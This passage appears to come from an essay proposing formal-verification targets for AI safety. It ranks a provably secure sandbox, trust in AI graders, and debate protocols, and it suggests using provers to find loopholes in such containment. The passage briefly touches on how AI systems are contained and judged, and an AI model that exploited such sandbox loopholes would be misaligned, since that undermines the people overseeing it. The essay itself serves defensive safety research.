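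The sandbox should probably come first. Developers could use the result whichever view of alignment turns out to be right, and they can inspect the code to see whether the proof applies. The problem about graders is more speculative, but solving it would help with the conceptual research that provers can't do, because people need to know how far they can trust the AI systems that judge that research.

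A complete mathematical definition of harm is a poor candidate for now, because people disagree about what it should include. General theories of learning need care, since a theorem explaining why training works may help companies train stronger models.

For any of these problems, people should examine the formal statement before an AI system tries to prove it, as experts did for the Riemann hypothesis. Safety researchers can start today on a sandbox or a debate protocol, using existing provers to look for loopholes.
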